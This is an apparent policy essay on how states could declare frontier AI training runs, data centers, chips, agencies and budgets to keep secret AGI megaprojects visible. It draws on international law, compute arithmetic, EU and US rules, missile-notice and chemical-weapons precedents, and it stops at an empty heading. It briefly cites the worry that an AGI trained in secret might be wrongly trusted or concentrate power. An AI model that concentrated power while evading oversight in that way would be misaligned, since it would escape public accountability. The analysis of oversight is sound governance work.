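# What a state could declare to keep its frontier AI development visible

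## What the declaration is and what it would have to show

A declaration is a formal statement of what a state holds, runs or plans, made in a fixed form and on a fixed schedule. States already declare chemical plants, nuclear material and biological research, and other governments start from these declarations when judging whether a state is keeping its promises. A state could do the same for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The declaration would have five parts: a register of large training runs, a list of data-center sites, an account of the AI chips the state and its companies hold, the name of a civilian agency in charge, and a budget. A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

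The declaration has the narrow aim of making it hard for a state to run a secret megaproject. A megaproject here is a large state programme to build the most capable AI, and it is secret if the state hides its existence, sites or spending from the public and from other states. The usual fear is that such a programme would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as people at every kind of mental work.

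A declaration commits a state to reporting its AI development truthfully and completely, but does not limit that development. A state could declare the largest AI programme in the world, run by its army, and still comply fully, whereas under a ban the programme itself would be a violation. A government can also issue a declaration alone, whenever it chooses, without accepting inspectors, and leave other states to check it with whatever means they have. A treaty with inspections needs the consent of every party, usually takes years to negotiate, and gives foreign officials a right to enter buildings.

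Governments are most likely to offer a bare promise, but a detailed declaration is easier to prove false. Suppose a government announces that it will not build AGI in a secret military project. To prove the announcement false, somebody has to find the secret project. Now suppose the government also states that on 1 January its territory held 100,000 AI chips of a given type at three named addresses. A foreign analyst can look at the cooling equipment at those addresses, add up chip exporters' sales to the country, and estimate the electricity supply. This statement could turn out wrong in many small ways, and any of them would be a warning. A nil declaration, a formal statement that a state has nothing to report under a heading, is also worth more than silence because it can be proved false.

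### Where the idea comes from

The worry about a secret national project took its present shape in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations, as quoted by the news outlet MeriTalk, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The quoted words do not mention secrecy, but the comparison to the Manhattan Project suggests it, because that was the secret crash project that built the first nuclear bomb during the Second World War (The Washington Times, 2024).

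Several replies followed, with different objections. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that states would sabotage such a project if they believed it was close to giving a rival a decisive lead in AI. They would do so by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. On this view, secrecy is dangerous because it leaves rivals to act on their worst guess. A declaration could reduce fear that comes from ignorance, but it could do little about a programme that is frightening even when accurately described. Rivals could also use a list of declared sites to choose targets.

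In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat now at RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, objected on grounds of American self-interest. They compared the Manhattan Project with the Apollo moon programme. Each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, which would be about $100 billion today. The Manhattan Project was classified, military and devoted to a single use, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with both civilian and military uses. They argued that a secret military project would make AI lose the public's trust, as nuclear power had through its association with weapons, and would start a militarised race with China. The United States might lose that race, they argued, because it would depend on power plants and data centers, which China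 builds quickly.

The declaration's civilian lead agency and published budget fit this contrast closely. Apollo is decent evidence that a state can spend on this scale openly and succeed, but weaker evidence that a state would choose to do so with AI, because Chessen and Martell themselves expect AGI to be critical to defence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argued most directly against secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He guessed that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to lengthen that gap while using the system to automate their own research. Only a few dozen people would then be able to check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and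 officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He warned that the group might wrongly conclude that the system is safe, or that the system might really obey them and give them more power than anyone has held before.

Kokotajlo once believed that openness would speed up the race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China's leadership would learn of an American project whatever the American public knew. His precedent is the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from Congress but not from Stalin. That is one case, and Stalin knew largely because of Soviet spies inside the project, so it does not establish that a foreign service would find a hidden AI programme today. If he is right, a declaration would tell the main rival little that is new, and legislators, citizens and smaller states without large intelligence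 services would gain most from it. The rival would still gain an official text to compare with its own spies' reports.

His remedies were aimed mostly at companies. He wanted chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, and he wanted reporting duties that nobody could meet while doing so: public scores for the best internal models, access for at least ten thousand outside researchers, and a published argument for why the system is safe. Those duties mostly concern what a model can do. A state's declaration would instead cover the chips, sites and runs used to make one, which outsiders can count more easily but which are a weaker guide to danger. A commenter on the essay doubted that publicity would spread power at all, since the developers or the president would still choose the system's goals and no working method exists for letting humanity as a whole decide. The same objection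 applies to a declaration, which would let others see a programme without giving them a vote in it.

### When a one-sided statement binds a state

A government can bind itself in international law without a treaty partner. The leading authority is a pair of cases that Australia and New Zealand brought against France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly, several times during 1974, that the tests of that summer would be the last above ground. In December 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that there was nothing left to decide, because these statements had created a legal obligation to stop. The Court looked for a publicly expressed intention to be bound. It did not require a signed document, anything in return, or acceptance by Australia and New Zealand.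 It added that when a state limits its own freedom of action, judges should read its words narrowly.

The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to codify international law, set out ten Guiding Principles on such statements in 2006. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always commit their state in this way, and other officials may be able to do so within their own field. Under the seventh principle, which matters most for AI, a statement creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and it is read narrowly if its scope is in doubt. Under the tenth, a state may not withdraw a statement arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms in the statement about withdrawal, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

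The best illustration of the narrow reading came in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests and New Zealand went back to the Court. The judges dismissed the request because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere, which France had stopped as promised.

An AI pledge could fail in the same way. A president who says that the country "is committed to transparency in advanced AI" has given other states nothing to hold the country to. A list of data centers is more specific, but it only reports facts as of a date. A state may lie in such a list, but the list alone doesn't commit the state to anything next year. The state would have to add a binding commitment alongside the list. For instance, a government might undertake towards all other states to publish, every 31 March, a list of each site on its territory or under its control that holds more than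 a given number of AI chips, and to give twelve months' notice before it stops publishing. The list would include the sites of its armed forces and intelligence services.

Each phrase in the declaration rules out a narrow reading. Without the mention of the armed forces, a government could say it had meant only commercial sites, and without "under its control" it could leave out computers it uses abroad. Computing abroad is already a concern. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The notice period matters because a state that wants to hide its AI development would have to announce it first or break its word.

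Careful legal wording does not make the commitment enforceable. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only when both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. For those two states, the benefit of careful wording would be mostly diplomatic. Other governments could quote the exact text, and a state that quietly abandoned its commitment would find it harder to claim that it had merely interpreted the text differently.

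### The arithmetic behind the entries

Much of what a declaration would count comes back to one quantity, the amount of computation that goes into a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the rate, in steps per second. For any training run:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform in a second. Chips differ, so a declaration needs a common unit. A convenient one is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. A reasonable working figure is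 40%.

An imaginary state, called the example state here, has 100,000 H100-equivalents at three sites. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs about 396 trillion operations a second, and all of them together perform about 4.0 × 10^19. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so a ninety-day run using every chip on one model would total about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

Half the chips running for twice as long perform the same total computation, so a declared chip count doesn't by itself show how large the state's largest training run was. It does limit how much computation all the runs together could have used. In a year the example state could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP at that utilisation. If its register of training runs added up to more, the register or the chip account would be wrong, or the chips would be running more efficiently than assumed.

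The reverse check is much weaker. If the register adds up to half the ceiling, the other half might have gone to answering users' questions, to small experiments, to idle time, or to a run the state left out.

Utilisation is the hardest term to verify. Outsiders can roughly estimate the number of chips from sales and the length of a run from electricity use, but the best record of utilisation is the operator's own logs. If the true figure were 30% instead of 40%, the compute used in the ninety-day run would fall by a quarter, to about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That could take the run below a reporting threshold, the size above which a state must declare a run, site or holding. A threshold in FLOP therefore needs a stated rule for measuring utilisation, or the state can pick the figure that suits it.

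### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a declaration's correctness and its completeness. A declaration is correct if everything the state declared is as described, and complete if nothing the state should have declared is missing.

Suppose the smallest of the example state's three sites holds 20,000 chips. If the state declares only 10,000 there, the declaration is incorrect, and a visitor who counted the machines would discover the error. But if it omits that site and describes the other two accurately, visitors could count the 80,000 chips at those two and confirm every entry without learning that the third site exists. The undeclared site could complete a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days.

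Checking what a state has declared, however thoroughly, mostly tests whether the declaration is correct. Evidence about whether it is complete has to come largely from other sources, such as exporters' records showing that more chips entered the country than it declared, an unexplained power line, or a defector. For a secret megaproject, completeness is nearly all that matters, because a government hiding one would presumably describe its ordinary data centers with great care.

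The main argument for declaring five things instead of one is that a state hiding a site must also hide the site's chips, runs and spending, and make each figure it adjusts agree with the others. If the budget pays for 100,000 chips and the chip account shows 80,000, someone will ask about the difference. But all five parts come from the same government, which can, with effort, make them agree. A match between the chip account and the budget is therefore weaker evidence than a match between the chip account and a foreign manufacturer's sales ledger.

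Completeness also depends on how the rules define what must be declared. A state that divided its chips among many small buildings, each below the reporting threshold, could omit them all and still have declared everything it had to.

### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

The United States and China, the two governments with the most to declare, began regular talks on AI risks only in September 2026. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their negotiating teams discussed the subject on the margins of trade consultations. President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin of 26 September, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House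 said both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Xinhua bulletin used "artificial intelligence".

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, leads the American side of the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed what he expected from it: an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, plus the direct channel for serious incidents. A declaration is also meant to prevent misunderstanding, but two governments could do everything on that list without telling each other how many chips they have. The incident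 channel is even further from a declaration, because it is used only after something has gone wrong, so a secret project that ran smoothly would never be reported through it.

Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for US-China relations as a whole, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement.

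That understanding does badly when tested against the legal points above. No written statement after the talks contained it, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, and they have yet to settle which operations count as "major" or how much human involvement is enough, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The public has only a finance minister's spoken summary of a conversation between two other people. It would be hard to find an obligation in that summary under the 2006 principles, and harder still to say what would breach it.

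Little is known about the November round of the dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue begins"), a Taiwanese news report, gave the date as 27 November and named Vice-Premier He Lifeng as Bessent's counterpart in September. But in December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue during the Shenzhen summit.

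In the same article, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that the two sides should align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents each must report. A declaration would also need agreed definitions of a site, a chip and a run, which are harder to settle.

Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A declaration would conflict less with that position than a treaty would, because it sets up no international regulator and limits nobody's training. But it would still require a president to publish how much computing power military and intelligence agencies use. The arrangements between the United States and China, as the two governments and the press have described them, do not commit either side to publishing a count of chips, a list of sites or a register of training runs.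 Other states with large data centers could make the declaration without waiting for either country.

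## Registering large training runs

A register of training runs would record the step that turns chips and electricity into a more capable model, so it comes closer than any other part of the declaration to what rival governments fear. It would also be the hardest part for outsiders to check, because a run can finish within weeks and leaves no building to inspect. Even if every entry were true, the register would be nearly worthless if it came out too late or its definitions excluded the important runs.

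### What an entry would hold

An entry could fit on half a page. The example state might file the following one for a ninety-day run on all 100,000 of its chips.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Operator | The national AI laboratory |
| Site | All three declared data centers |
| Expected size | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Start | Between 3 and 10 March |
| Expected end | Between 1 and 8 June |
| Purpose | General-purpose language model |
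| Funder | Science ministry 60%, a private company 40% |
| Military customer | None |

The sites and ministry funding listed for a training run have to match the state's site list and budget, and the declared chips have to be able to complete a run of that size between the stated dates. If the state declared the same size but claimed to finish in thirty days, its chips would have to run at 120% of their peak speed. Any analyst could see that either the entry was wrong or the state had more chips than it had declared.

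The register should define the operator as whoever decides what to train and controls the finished model, because a company that owns a data center often rents it to others and may know little about what they train.

Purpose is the weakest field because "general-purpose language model" would be true of nearly every large run, including one intended for an army. The register therefore has to rely on the line about military customers to identify such runs, and a state will be tempted to read that line narrowly. A workable rule might count a defence or intelligence body as a customer if it pays for any of the run, sets requirements for the model, or gets access that other buyers do not. An army that later buys the same product as everyone else would not count, but the state would have to amend the entry if a ministry took over the model after training. A state that enters "none" for military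 customers is making a small nil declaration, which a single leaked contract could prove false.

### Before, during or after the run

A state could register a run before it starts, when it crosses the reporting threshold, or after it ends. The timing matters because a large run could take only weeks. At about 4.0 × 10^19 operations a second, the example state's chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. H100 chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a run that could tolerate the lower precision would take about 15 days.

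Suppose the state published its register once a year, on 31 March. A run that began on 1 April would reach 10^26 FLOP on 30 April but would not appear in the register for another eleven months. In the meantime, the state could use the model for anything, including helping to train its successor. If Kokotajlo's guess of a three-to-nine-month lag is right, an annual register could be slower than ordinary news.

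Filing when a run crosses the threshold works better for very large runs. For the ninety-day run above, notice would come on day 29, with two months left. But if a run stopped just past 10^26 FLOP, the notice and the finished model would arrive on the same day. Filing after a run ends gives the most accurate figures, because the operator can read them from its logs, but it comes too late to influence the run.

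Other governments have time to ask about a training run before the model exists only if the state declares the run before it starts. This requires the state to reveal its plans, and some declarations will turn out wrong because operators postpone runs, abandon them halfway, or extend them when the results look good.

States have agreed to give advance notice of something at least as sensitive as a large training run. On 31 May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Earlier rules covered only some launches, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. A 1971 agreement applied only to missiles flying beyond national territory towards the other country, and a 1972 agreement relied on hazard warnings to ships and aircraft,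 which did not have to mention a missile.

The 1988 agreement has only six articles. The launching side gives the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact at least 24 hours ahead. The notice stays valid for four days, and nobody has to report a cancellation or a delay within that window. For a launch from a submarine, the launching side only has to name the sea or the quarter of the ocean. It also decides the size of the impact area and does not have to explain the launch's purpose.

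*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a history of launch notices, found no reported disruption since the agreement began. Russia says it kept sending notices after February 2023, when it stopped implementing New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. That treaty expired in February 2026, and neither side has since accused the other of stopping the notices. Governments keep most compliance information confidential, so the evidence is largely an absence of complaints.

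In December 2000 the two countries agreed to a more ambitious scheme but never put it into practice. They would have given notice of more kinds of missile and of all space launches, reported again within 48 hours after each launch, and shared early-warning data at a joint center in Moscow. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last and that broad, intrusive ones often fail. The comparison is imperfect because the larger scheme also ran into disputes over American missile defence, funding and legal liability, though the 1988 agreement survived the same disputes.

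China has exchanged missile launch notices with Russia since 2009 but has refused a similar agreement with the United States, citing operational security and the risk of intelligence gathering. But in 2024 it notified several countries, including the United States, before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific. China might be more willing to give occasional notice of a training run than to commit to giving notice every time.

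Advance notice is in some ways easier to arrange for missile launches than for training runs. Early-warning systems detect a launch within minutes, so other states can tell when no notice was given. They have no comparable way to see a run inside a data center. Giving notice also protects the launching state, because another nuclear power could mistake an unexplained missile for an attack, as Russian officers did with a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

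A state that starts a training run without giving notice faces no such immediate danger. It may face the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict, but saboteurs could also use a notice to decide when to act.

An AI version of the 1988 agreement would have short notices and flexible timing. A state might report the operator, sites and expected size fourteen days before a run, with a month-long window for starting it, and file the actual figures within thirty days of the end. It should not copy the agreement's rule on cancellations, because a state could let its notice lapse and secretly go ahead with the run, whereas everyone can see whether a missile has flown.

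### What existing law requires

Several governments have already written reporting rules for companies that train or release AI models.

| Rule | Trigger | When the authorities or the public learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP over all training | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | By the time of release |
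| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Developers register, but give no notice of each run |
| China, generative AI measures | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Around the launch of the service |
| United States, rule proposed in 2024 (never in force) | More than 10^26 operations | Every quarter, for runs planned in the next six months |

The EU rule comes closest to a working register of runs. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the current text of that part of the Act, sets a two-week deadline for notifying the Commission and requires it to publish a list of the models it classes as posing "systemic risk". The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when the two weeks begin. Companies allocate computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main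 run starts and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. They must give the figure to two significant digits and describe their method, and the estimate may be off by up to 30%.

On the example state's chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes less than three days. A company that made its estimate the day before starting and took the full two weeks to file could do so long after training ended. This delay matters more to a rival government worried about which models exist than to a regulator concerned with those that reach the market.

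Since January 2026, California's law has required developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. Neither law requires developers to announce a training run before it starts.

Under measures that took effect in China in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The requirement does not depend on how much computation was used to train the model, so a company that trains an enormous model and uses it only internally does not have to file anything under these measures.

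The United States briefly came closer to requiring advance notice. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, told companies to report both current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 to implement this. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule. The proposed rule remains a useful template for a national register, because a government that collected such reports could publish summaries of them.

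All these rules are aimed at companies, and defence work falls outside them in different ways. Article 2 of the EU Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work. The limits of this exclusion are uncertain because national security is hard to separate from public security, as a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog points out. An army's own model would usually escape the Act's duties anyway, because they apply to models supplied on the EU market in the course of business, not to a model an army trains for itself.

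California and New York cannot regulate the federal government's operations, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Executive Order 14110 left military and intelligence AI to a separate national security memorandum. The Chinese measures do not cover research or services that never reach the Chinese public, so they would exclude almost any secret military model.

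These laws would therefore not cover a secret megaproject. A state could close this gap with a pledge that covers every large run on its territory or under its control, including runs by or for its armed forces and intelligence services. A government can usually order its own ministries to report without new power over companies.

### A draft treaty that demands far more

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a much stricter text. Under the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. They would also report every run above 10^22 FLOP before it started, and hand over all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the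 total computation. (The draft has a separate register of chips.)

American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and better methods keep reducing that amount. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The example state's computers could complete such a run in about four minutes, or more than 100,000 of them in a year.

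A visibility pledge could require much less than the draft, whose inspectors need the code to check that a run uses approved methods and stays below the banned level. A declaration bans nothing, so it needs only enough detail that a hidden project would contradict it. Training code and data are also among a developer's most valuable secrets, and requiring them would give governments an easy reason to refuse the whole declaration. The example state could have at most 12 runs a year to register with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or about 120 with a threshold of 10^25.

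A high threshold would miss some impressive models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best American models in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The example state could do that much computation in 28 hours without reaching either threshold. This is tolerable if the aim is only to expose a megaproject, since a state trying to build the world's most capable AI would probably use as much computation as it could get. A reasonable compromise would be to register every run above 10^25 FLOP and require advance notice only above 10^26.

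### Hard cases

Every state would have to decide what counts as one training run, and a dishonest state would choose the definition that hid the most. Agreements to give notice of missile tests already have this problem. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give each other 72 hours' notice of ballistic missile tests, but Alberque and colleagues note that the agreement excludes cruise missiles and launches from submerged submarines.

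Reinforcement learning is the most common difficulty. Developers first pre-train a model in a long run on text and other data, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. If pre-training took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10^25, training would total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither stage alone would cross a 10^26 threshold.

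The best approach is to add up all the computation used to train a model over its life. The European Commission counts the computation for everything a developer does to a model from the start of the main pre-training run. It also counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Because developers keep updating models already in use, training may have no clear end. A state could file a new total each quarter for as long as the updates continue.

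Training compute is harder to count when one organisation further trains another's model. An intelligence agency could take a company's finished model, or one that anyone can download, and train it further on secret data. If the earlier training counted in full, the agency would have to register, but so would every start-up that made a small adjustment to a large model. A lower threshold that counted only the added training would distinguish the agency from the start-ups. Scher and colleagues use 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before their agreement. A state could apply a similar threshold only to its own armed forces and agencies.

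A state could also keep many runs just below the registration threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the example state could complete thirteen runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and register none of them. If these runs produced thirteen unrelated models, the register would lose little, because each model would be smaller than those it is meant to cover. The omission would matter more if each run continued from the last one's parameters, or if the developer merged the results into one model. Counting the total compute of related runs solves both problems, and the European Commission already does this when developers merge or reuse trained parameters.

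The register could also include the total compute used by all the runs too small to list. The thirteen runs would then add 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to that total, nearly everything the state's chips could do in a year, and other governments would want to know why small runs had used so much.

An honest error in estimating compute can leave a large run unregistered, just as evasion can. With the EU's 30% margin of error, a run that a developer estimates at 8 × 10^25 FLOP might use 1.04 × 10^26. A state should therefore register any run whose upper estimate exceeds the registration threshold.

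Training split across sites is easier to handle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. If the example state spread a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly over its chips, the smallest site would perform 2 × 10^25 and the other two would share the rest, so no site would reach 10^26 on its own. Each entry therefore has to cover a model and list every site used to train it. If some of the chips are abroad, the host state and the operator's state should both file entries. Both entries describe the same run, so a difference between them would be a warning.

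Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is harder to account for because the small model gains much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. The European Commission does not count the large model's training towards the small model's total. That makes sense when the large model has its own entry in the register, but not when a state is hiding it, or when it belongs to someone else and the developer has only collected its answers.

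The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. A register could adopt a similar rule and also require the state to name the frontier model. To hide the frontier model, the state would then have to omit the distilled one too or lie about its origin.

Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, and the example state could train it in about a week without reaching the threshold. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial models grow past the threshold and fill the register with runs that concern nobody.

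The EU's threshold dates from 2023 and is already outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 tens of models were about to pass it and the Commission had not committed to an update. The Commission can change the figure on its own authority. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

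The threshold in a declaration would need periodic revision, but a state that sets its own threshold could raise it just above the size of a run it wanted to keep secret. The state should therefore have to announce any change a year ahead and keep the old threshold for runs already under way. It could also promise to list its five largest runs each year, whatever their size. That rule would not go out of date as methods improved.

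A state could also require a model to be registered because of its abilities. The EU has a version of this, in which the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set their limits by ability, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, so an ability test cannot give advance notice.

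The register could also cover small, efficient models and distilled ones after they had been trained. A state might have thirty days to register any model that matched the weakest model in the previous year's register on an agreed set of tests. But the state would run those tests itself, on models that nobody outside had seen. Under this rule, hiding such a model would breach the pledge, but someone would still have to find the model to prove it.

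## How chemical weapons facility declarations work

Governments have reported chemical plants under common rules since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, whereas a state that registers its own AI training runs can decide for itself what to report and when. The convention bans developing, making, holding or using chemical weapons, and 193 states have joined it. It is a useful model for AI because it covers civilian industry as well as weapons. Many chemicals used in weapons are also used in plastics, inks and medicines, so members have to report ordinary factories as well as arsenals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, receives the reports and sends inspectors to check them.

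### The initial declaration

A new member must file its first declaration within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. The OPCW's *Article III*, the treaty text on declarations, begins by requiring any state with chemical weapons to give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory, along with a general plan for destroying them.

The state must also list every facility for producing chemical weapons that it has had at any time since 1 January 1946. It must separately declare laboratories, test sites and other facilities designed, built or used since 1946 "primarily for development of chemical weapons". A dishonest state could exploit the word "primarily", because a defence laboratory that spent a fifth of its time on nerve agents might not count.

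The duty to declare extends to any place under the state's "jurisdiction or control", which covers more than its own territory. Members must also declare whether they have supplied or received chemical weapons, or equipment for making them, since 1946. If one member reports a sale and the buyer reports no purchase, at least one declaration is wrong. If a state declares its AI chips unilaterally, others can't check its figures this way unless the exporting country also publishes figures.

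Most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had no chemical weapons when they joined, but they still had to file a declaration. Article III requires each member to "declare whether" it has weapons or production facilities, so a state with none must say so. For development laboratories, it only requires states to specify the facilities they have, so on the treaty's wording a blank could mean that a state has no laboratory or that it is hiding one. An AI declaration should require a yes-or-no answer under every heading.

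A state does not have to declare chemical weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and has not dug up, or that it dumped at sea before 1985. Its declaration can therefore be legally complete even if it omits old shells that are still in the ground.

### Reports from the chemical industry

The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 holds those with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin and VX. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. One of them is phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A fourth group covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, since some of those plants could switch to making weapons.

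The convention's Verification Annex sets a yearly quantity of a chemical above which a state must declare a site. For most chemicals, it also sets a higher quantity above which the site is open to routine inspection.

| Chemicals | Declare above | Routine inspection above | Next year's plans due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any amount, except research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories making under 100 g | Every declared facility | 90 days before the year starts |
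| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | 60 days before |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 60 days before |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 60 days before |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 60 days before |
| Unlisted organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Not required |
| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Not required |

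Members report the previous year's activity by about the end of March. They also have to forecast future activity, as the last column shows. If a company adds Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 work after its government has sent in the forecast, the government must report the addition at least five days before the work begins.

Two smaller rules are worth copying. A Schedule 2 site must be declared if it passed the threshold in any of the past three years or expects to in the next one, so an operator can't avoid declaring it by pausing for a year. A Schedule 3 plant gives its output only as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so other governments can see roughly how big the plant is without competitors learning how well it is doing.

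Like a threshold for training runs, these thresholds can miss a large total that is split into small parts. The Schedule 3 figure applies to each plant, so three plants making 25 tonnes each would all escape declaration, though together they make 75. Members also report their national imports and exports of these chemicals, which might expose the larger total. But importers' and exporters' figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different customs codes or a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, so a mismatch justifies asking for an explanation but proves very little.

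Lists also go out of date. The convention's members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. The ban already covered them, because it applies to any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity. The OPCW's director-general repeated this point in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), after five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a frog toxin called epibatidine. The convention uses lists to define what members must report and a broad definition to set what is forbidden. An AI pledge could similarly combine a FLOP threshold for routine entries with a general promise to run no secret megaproject.

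### What members may keep from one another

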